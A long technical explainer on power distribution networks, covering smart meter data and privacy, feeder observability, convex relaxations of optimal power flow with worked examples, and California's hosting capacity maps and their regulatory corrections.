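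Coverage is rising slowly because more than half of household installations now replace existing smart meters. The government has proposed completing the household roll-out by 2030, according to the UK Regulatory Policy Committee's assessment, *Smart Metering Policy Framework Design* (2025). Less data arrives than coverage suggests. The charity Citizens Advice (2026) found that 36% of people with smart meters regularly have to send readings to their supplier by hand.

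Great Britain is also changing settlement, the process that determines how much each supplier owes for the electricity its customers used in each half hour. Settlement for most homes used to rely on standard consumption profiles but is moving to actual half-hourly readings. By late July 2026, half of all meter points had moved, according to SmartestEnergy's *Half-hourly metering milestone reached* (2026). Suppliers must finish by 7 May 2027, under the timetable in Ofgem's *P487 Balancing and Settlement Code (BSC) proposed changes*.

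The move does not relax the privacy conditions in network operators' licences, but it gives suppliers a stronger reason to offer tariffs that shift demand to cheaper hours. Those tariffs could make the old assumptions about household demand less reliable.

### When measurements determine the state of a network

A network is observable if its measurements determine its state, meaning the voltage at every point. Engineers write the relation as

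z = h(x) + e

where z is the list of measurements, x is the unknown state, h is the network model and e is measurement error. Close to a given operating point, a matrix H can replace h. Its entries show how much each measurement changes when each unknown changes. The measurements determine the state only if H has as many independent rows as there are unknowns. Otherwise, several states fit the same data.

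Suppose that homes A, B and C are on one phase, in that order from the substation, and that each of the three stretches of cable has a resistance of 0.1 ohms out and back. If P is the power each home draws in watts, the voltage drop between the substation and C is approximately

(0.1 P_A + 0.2 P_B + 0.3 P_C) / 230

The substation supplies 12 kW at 229 V, and A's meter shows 2 kW. B and C have no communicating meters. Ignoring losses, they must draw 10 kW between them, but the data does not show how much each one uses.

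| Power drawn by B | Power drawn by C | Voltage at C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0 kW | 219.4 V |
| 5 kW | 5 kW | 217.3 V |
| 0 kW | 10 kW | 215.1 V |

All three states fit the readings because there are three unknown loads and only two independent measurements. The last state breaks the 216.2 V limit. A voltage reading from C would supply a third measurement, but it would have to be accurate, because an error of 1 V would shift the estimate of C's load by 2.3 kW.

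A real operator often knows less than this. National Grid reports that it does not routinely measure the load on individual low-voltage feeders. It estimates the load either by combining each customer's estimated annual consumption with a standard load profile, or by giving each customer an assumed share of the group's highest combined demand. That share is lower than the customer's own peak because customers do not all peak at the same time (load diversity). Some of the data behind these assumptions dates from the 1990s, before electric cars and heat pumps were common.

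National Grid says that these assumptions usually overestimate the maximum demand, which leaves spare capacity. But even a cautious total can hide a local problem. If the operator assumes that B and C have equal shares of the 10 kW, it calculates an acceptable 217.3 V at C. The equations have a single solution only because the operator has assumed the split. A verifier that covered every possible split would include the third row of the table, so it could not prove the street safe.

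### National Grid's trial in Milton Keynes

*Phase Identification Report* (Psarra, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of National Grid's test of whether smart meters could improve its phase records in an area of Milton Keynes with 46 substations and 8,809 properties. These substations had monitors, which most British substations of this type lack. About 47% of the properties had smart meters, and only 57% of those meters returned voltage data when the project first requested it.

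Surveyors visited the properties with a phase-finding device to establish which phase each was on. Matching each meter's voltage changes to those at the substation gave the right phase for 1,116 of 1,347 meters, or 83%. Clustering the meters without substation data was right for 80%. The survey therefore confirmed the first method's result for about one in eight properties in the whole area.

National Grid's own records were much worse. They listed a phase for only about a quarter of the properties, and just 52% of those entries matched the survey. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Psarra and colleagues thought the 52% figure might be an anomaly and recommended a separate check of the records.

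Both accuracy figures are somewhat too high. The surveyors' device assumed that the three phases peak in the usual order, which led to wrong labels at some substations. The researchers corrected six of these by trying every relabelling and choosing the one that best matched their algorithm's output. They also used the survey to decide which phase each cluster represented, and an operator without a survey could take neither step.

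The matching method was over 95% accurate at ten substations with more than 20 meters each, but at another it was right for only 24 of 69 meters. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including survey errors and phases whose voltages were too alike.

Six hours of one-minute averages were enough for the matching method to reach its full accuracy, but it needed at least a week of half-hourly averages. Clustering was less accurate with half-hourly data even over four months, averaging 71% per substation against 78% with one-minute data. One reason is that each meter starts its half-hour intervals at a different time, so the averages do not cover exactly the same events.

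The project also found customers recorded on the wrong feeder or substation. A companion study, *MPAN to Feeder Association Analysis Report* (Psarra, Al-Hariri and Gardner, 2023), warns that these errors make aggregated readings unreliable. Aggregation also makes the errors harder to correct, because once National Grid has deleted the individual readings, it cannot move one home's consumption from one feeder's total to another's. It would have to collect the readings again, if the meter still stored them.

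### The case for privacy

Half-hourly readings can show when people get up, leave home and go to bed, and whether they are away on holiday. More frequent readings can reveal which appliances they use. A burglar, a violent former partner or an insurer could exploit this information. Households cannot reasonably live without electricity, and they cannot choose a different network operator. An operator's promise about how it will use the data cannot protect them from a hacker or a future change in the law.

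National Grid says that it mainly needs to know how much energy moves through each part of the network, and that it is not typically interested in the consumption patterns of individual households.

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), an American appeals court considered smart-meter readings that a city-owned electricity utility in Illinois collected every 15 minutes. The court ruled that collecting them was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, because the data revealed what happened inside people's homes. But it found the search reasonable, since the city was modernising its grid and not looking for evidence of crimes. The judges cautioned that they might decide differently if a city collected data more often or gave the police easy access to it.

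Aggregation gives only partial protection in small groups. In a group of three, a resident who knows that one neighbour is away can subtract their own use from the total and learn the other neighbour's. Publishing totals at two levels creates a similar risk. If a substation has 42 meters and one of its two feeders has 40, subtracting the feeder's total from the substation's reveals the combined use of the other two homes. A five-meter minimum does not prevent this by itself, so protection depends on the risk review National Grid carries out before publication.

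### What the technical alternatives cost

Network operators could instead collect voltage without consumption. National Grid's privacy plan defines consumption data as active and reactive energy imports, which leaves voltage out. A home's voltage also depends on its neighbours, so it reveals less about the household than consumption does, though a one-minute reading could still show the kettle's 5.2 V drop. Load estimates are less accurate without consumption data, as the 2.3 kW error in the three-home example shows.

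Australia has gone further. A 2024 rule change by the Australian Energy Market Commission entitles distributors to basic power-quality data from smart meters, including voltage and current. These data are much more useful for modelling a street, but voltage and current together largely reveal how much power a home is using.

Operators could also add random noise to their totals. Differential privacy, one of the techniques in *Balancing Privacy and Access to Smart Meter Data*, limits how much any one home can affect the probability of a published result. Suppose each home draws between 0 and 10 kW and can change that probability by a factor of at most e (about 2.7). A standard method then adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 kW to each half-hourly total. That is under 5% of a 300 kW substation load but 35% of a 40 kW feeder load. Protecting a whole day of 48 readings to the same standard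 would require 48 times as much noise. Because the noise has no upper limit, a proof based on the noisy totals could offer only a probabilistic guarantee.

A third option is for the meter to do the calculation and send only the result. In the three-home example, C's meter could send an alert whenever the voltage fell below 216.2 V. If it sent none, the operator would know that C was drawing no more than about 7.4 kW, without seeing its actual consumption. This works only if the operator can tell whether a missing alert means a safe voltage or a broken meter. The operator would also lose the detailed readings it needs to find clock errors or wrong phase labels.

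Substation monitors avoid most of the privacy problem because they measure whole feeders. They can also report the current on each phase far more promptly than household meters do. National Grid estimates that it would need hundreds of thousands of devices to get data similar to that from smart meters. Even then, a substation monitor would not show whether B or C was drawing the 10 kW, so the operator would still need a measurement near the end of the street.

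## Power flow on a feeder: when a convex relaxation gives the true answer

Even with perfect records and plenty of measurements, an operator has to calculate how much power each home may export or draw. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. It involves choosing the output of every controllable device to minimize some quantity, such as the energy lost in the wires, while keeping all voltages and currents within their limits.

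The problem is hard in general. Dai (2026), in *DistFlow and Its Conic Relaxation*, cites a proof that just deciding whether an acceptable operating point exists is NP-hard, even on a network without loops, which means no known method is fast in every case. On many feeders, however, an easier problem has the same solution, and proven conditions guarantee this. When those conditions fail, the easier problem's solution can include an export that breaks the voltage limit.

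### The DistFlow equations

Baran and Wu introduced the DistFlow equations in 1989 to decide where to put capacitors on a feeder. The equations assume balanced phases. Each node i has one line leading towards the substation, which ends at node j. In the form used by Gan, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Exact Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow in Radial Networks*, the equations are:

Active power: P_i = p_i + Σ (P_h − r_h ℓ_h)

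Reactive power: Q_i = q_i + Σ (Q_h − x_h ℓ_h)

Voltage: v_i − v_j = 2(r_i P_i + x_i Q_i) − (r_i² + x_i²) ℓ_i

Current: ℓ_i = (P_i² + Q_i²) / v_i

- p_i and q_i are the active and reactive power that customers at node i send into the network. They are negative when customers draw power.
- P_i and Q_i are the active and reactive power entering the line from node i towards the substation.
- r_i and x_i are the resistance and reactance of that line.
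- ℓ_i is the square of the current in the line, and v_i is the square of the voltage at node i.
- The sums run over every node h whose line leads directly to node i from further out.

All quantities are in per unit, and the substation voltage is fixed. Each line carries what its own node exports plus what arrives from further out, minus the losses on the way. Leaving the ℓ term out of the voltage equation gives the earlier, less exact rule ΔV ≈ (RP + XQ)/V.

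The equations also leave out the angles of the voltages and currents, meaning their timing within each cycle. Farivar and Low proved in *Branch Flow Model* (2012) that this loses nothing on a network without loops, because the angles can be recovered afterwards. Around a loop, the angle differences must add up to zero, but a solution of the DistFlow equations may not satisfy this. *On the Tightness of the Second-Order Cone Relaxation* (2026) warns that, in one model of looped networks, the relaxation's solution may not correspond to a real operating point even when there is no gap.

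### Loosening the current equation

If we treat ℓ as a separate unknown, the power and voltage equations are linear and only the current equation is nonlinear. A point halfway between two solutions of the current equation is usually not a solution, so the set of solutions is not convex. A solver can then stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

The relaxation replaces the equality with an inequality:

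ℓ_i ≥ (P_i² + Q_i²) / v_i

The points that satisfy this make up a convex set called a second-order cone. If the cost and the other limits are also convex, any local optimum is the best solution overall, and standard solvers find it quickly. Devices that can only be on or off, such as some car chargers, break this condition, so *From Electrical Power Flows to Unsplittabe Flows* (Elbassioni, Chau and Khonji, 2017) develops a separate approximation method for them.

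The relaxed problem allows more current than the power flow produces. The relaxation is exact if all its optimal solutions satisfy the original equality. This often happens because extra current causes extra losses, which usually add to the cost. The exception is when the losses help to meet a limit.

### An export that the relaxation wrongly accepts

Suppose one home exports 0.6 through a single line with r = 0.1 and x = 0. The substation voltage is 1, and the home's voltage must not exceed 1.05. If 1 per unit means 230 V and 10 kW, the home exports 6 kW through 0.53 ohms. The voltage equation becomes

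v = 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1² × ℓ = 1.12 − 0.01ℓ

The limit on v is 1.05², or 1.1025. The true squared current, ℓ = 0.32, gives a voltage of 1.057, which is above the 1.05 limit. The relaxation allows a larger ℓ, and at ℓ = 1.75 the voltage falls to exactly 1.05.

| | True power flow | Relaxed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Squared current | 0.32 | 1.75 |
| Current in the 230 V example | 25 A | 58 A |
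| Power lost in the line | 0.032 | 0.175 |
| Power reaching the substation | 0.568 | 0.425 |
| Voltage at the home | 1.057 | 1.050 |

The relaxed solution is physically impossible. It keeps the voltage down by turning 1.75 kW of the home's solar power into heat in the wire, when the real loss would be about 0.32 kW. At a home voltage of 1.05, the voltage difference across the line is 0.05, so the current is 0.5 and the true export limit is 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525.

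This failure arises when homes export power and upper voltage limits apply, because additional current lowers the calculated voltage at the home. When a home draws power, its voltage is already below the substation's, and extra current would only push it closer to the lower limit. Elbassioni and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the upper voltage limits can be dropped if customers only draw power, a condition that no longer holds when homes export rooftop solar.

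Whether the relaxation gives the true answer also depends on the objective. Once the relaxed voltage reaches its limit, each additional unit of export requires two units of fictitious loss, so the power reaching the substation falls by one unit. The relaxation therefore gives the correct export, 0.525, when the operator maximises the power reaching the substation, but a wrong answer when the operator maximises the home's export, which is a natural objective when calculating export limits. Dai cites 2026 work by Moring, Molzahn and Mathieu on inexact relaxations in this kind of calculation.

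With no other limits, the relaxation would allow exports of up to 21.5, about 41 times the true limit. A current rating of 1 on the line lowers this maximum to 0.5625, which is still 7% too high.

### Exactness when customers can absorb more power

Farivar and Low proved that the relaxation is exact if there is no upper bound on the active or reactive load at any node:

p_i^c,max = q_i^c,max = ∞ for every node i

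Here p_i^c and q_i^c are the active and reactive power that customers at node i consume. The cost must be convex, increase with every ℓ, never increase when customers consume more, and not depend directly on the line flows. The original problem must also have a solution.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal relaxed solution has too much current in one line. Reducing that line's ℓ by a small amount ε saves rε of active power and xε of reactive power, which can be split equally between the customers at the line's two ends. All the power balances still hold, and the voltages do not change. The lower ℓ reduces the cost, so the original solution was not optimal.

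In the one-line example, reducing ℓ from 1.75 to 0.25 saves 0.15 of active power. The home consumes half of this, 0.075, so its net export falls from 0.6 to 0.525, which is exactly the true limit.

*A Thermal-Electrical Co-Optimization Framework for Active Distribution Grids* (2026) says that the assumption that homes can consume unlimited power generally fails in realistic settings, especially where loads are fixed. Reducing solar output has the same effect on the equations as increasing load, so a home with an adjustable inverter can often make the necessary change. But the theorem still does not apply if the objective is to maximise exports, because extra consumption then makes the result worse, which violates the condition on cost.

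### Exactness when voltages stay below their upper limits

Gan and colleagues allow limits on load but restrict voltage instead. Their theorem requires the cost to rise with the power drawn from the substation, and every line to have both resistance and reactance. It also requires two conditions, C1 and C2.

C2 uses an estimate, v̂_i, of the squared voltage at each node, calculated by leaving the ℓ terms out of DistFlow. Every optimal solution of the relaxation must satisfy

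v̂_i ≤ v_i^max at every node i

The losses that the estimate ignores can only lower the voltage, so v̂_i is never below the true value. In the one-line example, v̂ is 1.12, above the limit of 1.1025, so C2 fails.

C1 concerns how a change in losses spreads through the feeder. If the losses on one line fell, more active and reactive power would have to flow towards the substation on every line closer to it. To state this in symbols, number the nodes along a path outwards from the substation and define

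u_i = (r_i, x_i)ᵀ

A_i = I − (2 / v_i^min) u_i (P̂_i⁺, Q̂_i⁺)

where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and v_i^min is the square of the lowest permitted voltage. P̂_i⁺ is the largest total active power that node i and all nodes beyond it could export, or zero if they can only draw power. Q̂_i⁺ is the same for reactive power. C1 requires both entries of

A_s A_(s+1) … A_(t−1) u_t

to be positive for every stretch from s to t on every path.

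Consider a transformer with r = 0.01 and x = 0.04, followed by a cable with r = 0.1 and x = 0.025, all in per unit of the transformer's rating. The lowest permitted voltage is 0.94, and the homes export only active power. The product for the two lines together is then

A_1 u_2 = (0.1 − 0.0023P̂, 0.025 − 0.0091P̂)

Both entries are positive until possible exports reach about 2.8 times the transformer's rating, so C1 is a mild condition on this feeder. An operator can check it before solving anything, and it always holds if customers only draw power.

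C2 is less convenient because it depends on the solution. Gan and colleagues therefore add v̂_i ≤ v_i^max to the problem as a constraint. The relaxation of this stricter problem is exact whenever C1 holds. In the one-line example, the constraint lowers the highest permitted export from 0.525 to 0.5125, so the home loses 2.4% of its true limit. (The theorem needs a little reactance on the line, but this would barely change the figures.)

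Gan and colleagues found that C1 held on four standard test feeders and two real networks in southern California, one of which had solar capacity equal to 130% of its peak load. This is good evidence that C1 is realistic for balanced feeders, but much weaker evidence for residential streets. The four standard feeders are actually unbalanced, but the researchers split each load equally among the phases and treated the phases as three separate, identical networks.

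### Results from October 2026

Real feeders often have controllable batteries at some nodes and fixed loads at others, so the feeder as a whole may satisfy neither theorem's conditions. Dai divides the feeder into regions and checks each one separately. Dai uses Farivar and Low's adjustment where both ends of a line have controllable devices. Elsewhere, Dai checks how voltages and losses respond when the devices' power stays fixed.

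The method assigns each loosened equation a multiplier, which measures how the optimal cost responds to a small change in that equation. If all the multipliers are positive, every optimal solution of the relaxation satisfies the original equations. In the one-line example with an adjustable home inverter, they are all positive if power reaching the substation is worth more than power leaving the home, which agrees with the calculation above.

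Dai's result also suggests putting controllable devices at both ends of a line with large reverse flows, because the line is then easier to certify if the devices have room to adjust. But some of the checks require a candidate solution of the original problem, so an operator cannot complete them in advance. The relaxation may still be exact even if a check fails.

These results concern optimal solutions, but a controller may have good reasons to run a feeder at some other point, so a result that covers those points too is more useful for safety. Liu and Paolone (2026), in *Explicit Convex Inner Approximation of TSO-DSO Flexibility Regions*, add constraints to the relaxation and prove that, under stated conditions, every point it accepts corresponds to a real operating point of the feeder, with the same power at every home and all voltages and currents within limits.

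Their proof constructs the real counterpart in steps:

1. Keep the power at every home fixed.
2. Calculate the current in each line from the original current equation.
3. Use these currents to update the power flows and voltages.
4. Repeat until the values settle.

One condition is ρ(E) < 1, where E is a matrix that bounds how strongly a change in the currents in one round affects the currents in the next. The spectral radius ρ(E) is the largest absolute value of E's eigenvalues, and if it is below 1, the corrections converge to zero. Another condition ensures that later corrections do not push any voltage below its starting value. The extra constraints keep voltages below the upper limit even when losses are ignored. On the one-line feeder, they rule out an export of 0.6 and allow at most 0.5125, as does the stricter problem of Gan and colleagues.

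Liu and Paolone calculate how much active and reactive power a feeder can exchange with the transmission system. Earlier methods found points on the boundary of the possible range and treated everything inside as possible, although the range can contain holes. Liu and Paolone give conditions that rule out holes inside a continuously traced boundary. A computer can trace only a finite number of points, so their algorithms also use numerical checks. In most of their test cases, the resulting region covered a large share of the available range.

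### Three unbalanced phases

On an unbalanced feeder, each node has three complex voltages, and each line has a 3 × 3 matrix in place of a single resistance and reactance. The off-diagonal entries describe how current in one phase changes the voltage in another. Including the neutral shift described earlier requires a fourth row and column for the neutral.

The angles between phases now affect the result, so squared voltages are no longer enough. Fang, Toler and colleagues (2026), in *DOE-Constrained Distributed Battery Coordination in Unbalanced Distribution Networks*, put all the phase voltages into one column V and form the matrix

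W = V Vᴴ

where Vᴴ is the conjugate transpose of V. The diagonal entries of W are the squared voltages, and the others are products of two different voltages. The power at every node is a linear function of these entries. The difficulty is that W must come from a single set of voltages, which is true if it is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one.

The semidefinite relaxation drops the rank condition. If two voltages have magnitude 1, their product must also have magnitude 1, but the relaxation accepts any product with a magnitude between 0 and 1. The remaining problem is convex but large, since a feeder with 100 three-phase nodes needs a 300 × 300 matrix.

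Convex relaxations for such networks date back to at least *Convex Relaxations and Linear Approximation for Optimal Power Flow* (2014), but they are not exact in every case. Suppose a three-phase feeder consists of three copies of the one-line example, one on each phase, with no coupling between them. The semidefinite relaxation then allows the same impossible export of 0.6. Any proof of exactness therefore needs further conditions, and Dai lists extending the regional method to unbalanced networks as an open problem.

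Fang and colleagues prove a partial result for the dynamic operating envelopes they calculate, which are time-varying limits on how much power a customer may export or import. For two batteries, the permitted combinations form a rectangle, with one battery's power on each axis. Because the relaxed problem is convex, the whole rectangle is acceptable in the relaxation if its four corners are.

For the real network, the proof covers only the corners of the rectangle, not the points inside it, where a battery will spend most of its time. The proof also requires conditions that depend partly on how the operator weighs losses and risk, and it applies to at least a chosen share of the sampled demand scenarios. The number of corners doubles with each added battery, as the combinations did in the earlier 20-home example.

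Fang and colleagues simulated a day on a modified 13-node feeder, using demand scenarios they had not used to set the limits. The limits prevented all the voltage violations the researchers checked for, and the batteries kept 94.6% of the trading profit they would have made without limits. This is encouraging, but the test had only two 1 kW batteries, and the model does not represent the neutral wire separately.

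### What each method can prove

A relaxation includes every real solution along with some impossible ones, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Narimani, Davis and Molzahn (2025), in *Certifying the Nonexistence of Feasible Paths Between Power System Operating Points*, used this to prove that some test networks have acceptable operating points in separate regions, so a controller could not move between them without breaking a limit. They placed a plane between two acceptable points and showed that a relaxed problem restricted to that plane had no solution. If the relaxed problem has a solution, the test is inconclusive.

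An inner approximation, by contrast, contains only points that are acceptable in the full model, but may not contain all of them. The one-line example, with a current rating of 1, shows how the two methods complement each other.

| Home's export | True result | Relaxation | Inner approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5125 | Acceptable | Accepts, which proves nothing | Proves it acceptable |
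| 0.5125 to 0.525 | Acceptable | Accepts, which proves nothing | Cannot decide |
| 0.525 to 0.5625 | Voltage too high | Accepts wrongly | Cannot decide |
| Above 0.5625 | Voltage too high | Proves it unacceptable | Cannot decide |

A controller that must never break a limit should therefore stay within the inner approximation. The relaxation is more useful to a planner who wants to know whether a request is impossible.

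Linear models are faster than either, and many operators' tools use them. Without a bound on its error, a linear model cannot prove whether a point is acceptable. For balanced feeders, *Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow, Part I* (Low, 2014) describes simple bounds that follow from the linear form of DistFlow. The linear voltage estimate is never too low, so it is safe for checking the upper limit but not the lower one. If the home in the example draws 0.58, the linear estimate is 0.9402, just above a lower limit of 0.94, but the true voltage is 0.938, which is below the limit.

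This one-sided bound does not directly apply to three phases, because a current that lowers the voltage on one phase can raise it on another. An operator of an unbalanced street would need a separate error bound or a full power flow check of each proposed operating point, which would cover only the points tested.

All these proofs also assume that the line's recorded resistance is correct. If the true resistance in the example were 0.11 instead of the recorded 0.10, an export of 0.5125, which the inner approximation had proved acceptable, would raise the voltage to 1.0535. The true export limit would be 0.477, about 9% below the 0.525 calculated from the records. A 10% error in the records would therefore lower the limit by far more than the 2.4% that the home gives up to make the relaxation exact.

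## California's hosting capacity maps

Utilities also have to judge in advance how many solar panels and car chargers a feeder can take. A feeder's hosting capacity is the amount of generation or load it can accept without exceeding its limits or needing upgrades. California's three large investor-owned utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison (SCE) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), publish maps showing the estimated hosting capacity of each section of their lines.

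State regulators have spent more than ten years trying to make these maps reliable. When consultants compared PG&E's figures with 277 real applications, projects that fitted within the mapped capacity needed grid work about as often as projects that exceeded it.

### How the utilities calculate the figure

A 2013 state law required the utilities to identify good locations for DERs, and they published the first, limited maps in July 2015. In 2017, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) set the method for calculating hosting capacity, called Integration Capacity Analysis. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Improvements to Distribution Planning and Project Execution Process* (2024) recounts this history.

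Formally, the hosting capacity for new generation at line section i is

H_i = max { p ≥ 0 : g_k(q, s) ≤ 0 for every q from 0 to p, every limit k and every state s in S }

Here p is the new generation at that section, and s is a state of the feeder, meaning its loads, existing generation and equipment settings. The function g_k is positive when the feeder breaks limit k, and S is the set of states the planner checks.

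A CPUC staff proposal describes how the utilities find this number:

1. Build a power flow model of the feeder as it is.
2. Add a small amount of generation at one section, such as 10 or 100 kW, and run the power flow.
3. Keep adding until the feeder breaks the limit under test, and record the largest amount that did not break it.
4. Repeat for the other limits, and take the smallest result.

| Limit | What it rules out | Applies to |
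|---|---|---|
| Thermal | Overloaded equipment | Generation and load |
| Steady-state voltage | Voltage outside 118–126 V on a 120 V scale (114–126 V at SDG&E) | Generation and load |
| Voltage fluctuation | A voltage change of more than 3% | Generation, and load at PG&E and SCE |
| Protection | Generation that stops protective devices from detecting faults at the end of the line | Generation |
| Operational flexibility | Reverse power flow through remotely monitored equipment | Generation |

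The utilities calculate results for 24 hours in each of 12 months, with a low-load and a high-load case for each hour, so S has 576 states. The headline figure is the lowest of the 576 results. Because it covers only those states, an unusually sunny day with even lower demand could still break a limit.

Each calculation adds generation at only one place, so the figures for different sections cannot be added together. If two sections share a transformer with 500 kW to spare, the map can show 500 kW for each.

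The analysis also leaves out the pole transformers and low-voltage wires that serve homes, according to the CPUC's *Resolution E-5440* (2026). To allow for the voltage drop in those wires, the CPUC let SCE raise its lower limit from 114 to 118 V in 2021. The upper limit is 126 V, the same as at the customer's connection, which leaves no allowance for the voltage rise when homes export power. A medium-voltage line at the equivalent of 125.5 V would pass, but a home whose exports raised the voltage by another 1 V would be at 126.5 V, above the limit.

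### How the figure affects connections

Since 2022, the utilities have checked generation projects against the maps to decide which can skip a supplemental review. An exporting project above a minimum size passes the check if it is no larger than 90% of the mapped capacity, which leaves a 10% buffer that the utilities had asked for. The check replaced a cruder one based on 15% of peak load, according to Mammoth Times' *California DER interconnection simplified by ‘groundbreaking’ new rule*.

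The buffer is small compared with likely modelling errors. Suppose a line is at 123 V and is allowed to rise to 126 V. Voltage rises roughly in proportion to export, so the buffer covers an error of only about 0.3 V in the starting voltage.

Using the lowest figure of the year wastes capacity at other times. Since July 2025, PG&E's *Limited Generation Profile Procedures* has therefore let applicants propose an export limit that varies with time. The customer sets this schedule in advance, whereas South Australia's flexible export limits change through the day. The schedule allows more solar and battery export without upgrades. However, it removes the hidden safety margin that a generator sized for the worst hour has in nearly every other hour, so all the hourly figures must be right.

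### Lines with no capacity

The first full maps, published in 2019, contained obvious errors. PG&E's map showed no room for new generation anywhere on its grid and left out 30% of the system, according to CleanTechnica's *Expected California Ruling* (2024). All three utilities' maps showed no room for new load across most of their networks. The Interstate Renewable Energy Council (IREC), a non-profit that works on grid connection rules, reported the problems. In 2021, the CPUC ordered the utilities to validate their data, according to pv magazine USA's *California allows flexible interconnection for distributed solar storage to avoid grid upgrades* (2025).

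In 2022, SCE found another error through its own checks. Its model understated customers' load and, as a result, counted existing DERs twice. SCE needed a 180-day extension before it could use its generation figures in connection decisions.

The maps still often showed zero capacity for new load. In comments that the CPUC staff quote, IREC counted 1,065,364 points on SCE's network with no capacity in at least one of the 576 cases, or 83% of the total. The share for SDG&E was 70%. The staff's own June 2023 figures, which count line sections instead of points, were 76% for SCE and about 60% for SDG&E.

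PG&E reduced its share from 65% in February 2018 to 25% in June 2023, mainly by changing its model. It lowered the minimum voltage from 119 to 118 V, corrected how it stored equipment settings, tracked failed calculations and updated load data every two months rather than as rarely as once a year. The voltage change alone can make a large difference. A line already at 118.5 V has no capacity under a 119 V minimum but has some under a 118 V minimum, even though the line itself is unchanged.

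Verdant Associates, the CPUC staff's consultant, concluded that SCE's and SDG&E's shares of zeros should be about the same as PG&E's or lower. Two studies of future electrification had found that PG&E would need the most expensive upgrades of the three utilities, which is hard to reconcile with its map showing the most room.

### Comparing the map with engineers' decisions

Verdant also checked PG&E's generation figures against what happened to 277 connection applications.

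| Mapped capacity | Needed an upgrade or other grid work | Did not | Share needing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than the project | 31 | 60 | 34% |
| Smaller than the project | 57 | 129 | 31% |

The map matched the outcome in 117 cases, or 42%. The difference between 34% and 31% could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, so the map gave no useful information about which of these projects would need work.

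The utilities have a reasonable explanation for the 129 projects that looked too large but needed nothing. Many of the limits concern voltage, and an engineer can often fix a voltage problem by changing equipment settings, which the automated calculation does not do. The staff proposal gives $2,500 as an example of the cost of such a change, compared with $30,000 for a transformer and millions of dollars for a substation.

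This does not explain the 31 projects that appeared to fit but needed work. Errors of this kind matter more for safety, because a controller that relied on the map would allow too much export. Some of these errors may involve equipment that the analysis leaves out, but Verdant's figures are not broken down by cause.

### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, SDG&E told the CPUC that it had no outstanding problems to fix. PG&E reported that some equipment settings were wrong and that some generation projects waiting to connect were mapped incorrectly. SCE's map was missing more than 1,000 circuits because SCE could not produce usable results for them. By mid-December, 311 were still missing, mostly circuits with loops, which need more complex models. The CPUC ordered SCE to restore them all by 30 September 2026.

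SCE also defended its zeros, saying they were accurate because it had used the right inputs and followed the approved method. In April 2026, the CPUC gave separate names to the two meanings of accuracy in this dispute. "Accuracy" now means following the method correctly, and "alignment" means agreeing with what engineers decide about real projects. Under these definitions, a figure can be accurate even if it wrongly predicts what a project will need.

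SCE's map appears to match actual grid conditions poorly. IREC's *Pending Resolution from California Regulators Risks Millions in Utility Ratepayer Investments* (2026) cites an SCE report on 507 applications for car charging, in which the map disagreed with actual conditions in 43% of cases. IREC acknowledges that the underlying data were of poor quality.

The maps' figures can also be out of date. The 2017 decision required monthly updates for circuits with upgrades or new DERs, but PG&E and SCE argued that they did not have to update every changed circuit within a month. The CPUC rejected this reading. A utility must now propose remedies if it updates fewer than 98% of changed circuits in at least three months out of six.

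The CPUC also ordered SDG&E to stop withholding capacity figures on privacy grounds. For circuits with fewer than 15 customers, or where one customer uses more than 15% of the power, the utilities may hide data that could reveal a customer's load. SDG&E had been hiding all its results for such circuits.

Starting in January 2027, the utilities must report how often their maps agree with engineers' decisions, and after their July 2027 reports they must propose improvements to the method. The CPUC's *Decision Revising the Integration Capacity Analysis Workshop Schedule* (2026), proposed in July, would reduce public workshops on the maps from four a year to two. The CPUC's Public Advocates Office opposed the change because quarterly workshops help get errors corrected sooner.

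### Worst-case and probabilistic hosting capacity

California's method asks how much one project can add at a known place. A planner who wants to know how much rooftop solar a whole street can take does not know which homes will install it. If x is a list of how much each home installs, there are two ways to define the street's hosting capacity:

- The worst-case capacity is the largest total C such that every x adding up to C or less respects all the limits.
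- The probabilistic capacity is the largest C for which the probability of breaking a limit is at most a chosen risk level α, given an assumed distribution of x.

Planners usually estimate the probability with a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws:

1. Choose a total amount of solar capacity.
2. Draw the locations and sizes of the installations at random from the assumed distribution.
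3. Run a power flow for the relevant hours, and record whether any limit breaks.
4. Repeat many times, and calculate the share of draws with a violation.
5. Increase the total and start again, until the share exceeds α.

Suppose ten homes lie along one cable, on the same phase, with 0.02 ohms in each segment. Each home with solar panels exports 21.7 A, or 5 kW at 230 V. An exporting home at position k raises the voltage at the far end by 0.02 × k × 21.7 V, counting only the phase conductor. The total rise is 2.6 V if the first three homes export and 11.7 V if the last three do. Including a neutral of the same size would double both figures.

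If the cable starts at 245 V and the limit is 253 V, the voltage can rise by 8 V. The street is small enough to check every arrangement instead of sampling at random.

| Homes exporting | Possible arrangements | Share that break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 45 | 2% |
| 3 | 120 | 33% |
| 4 | 210 | 76% |
| 5 | 252 | 97% |
| 6 | 210 | 100% |

The cable's worst-case capacity is one home, or 5 kW. If every arrangement is equally likely, the capacity at a risk level of 5% is two homes, or 10 kW. With the most favourable arrangement, five homes could export a total of 25 kW.

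A 5% risk means that up to 5% of the imagined arrangements break the voltage limit, not that the voltage is too high 5% of the time. A real street has only one arrangement, so its voltage may be too high on every sunny day or never.

### How much the assumptions matter

Small changes to the model can greatly change the result. The table shows results for three exporting homes, with one assumption changed at a time.

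| Assumption | Share of arrangements that break the limit |
|---|---|
| Original example | 33% |
| Cable starts at 243 V | 6% |
| Cable starts at 247 V | 74% |
| Every home uses 460 W while the sun shines | 6% |
| Each exporting inverter absorbs 2,000 units of reactive power | 19% |
| Model uses hourly average output, at 80% of the peak | 6% |
| Model includes a 0.05 ohm wire from the street to each home | 58% |

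The inverter row assumes that the cable's reactance is a quarter of its resistance. Standards for how inverters respond to voltage therefore affect hosting capacity, but only if installers apply the right settings.

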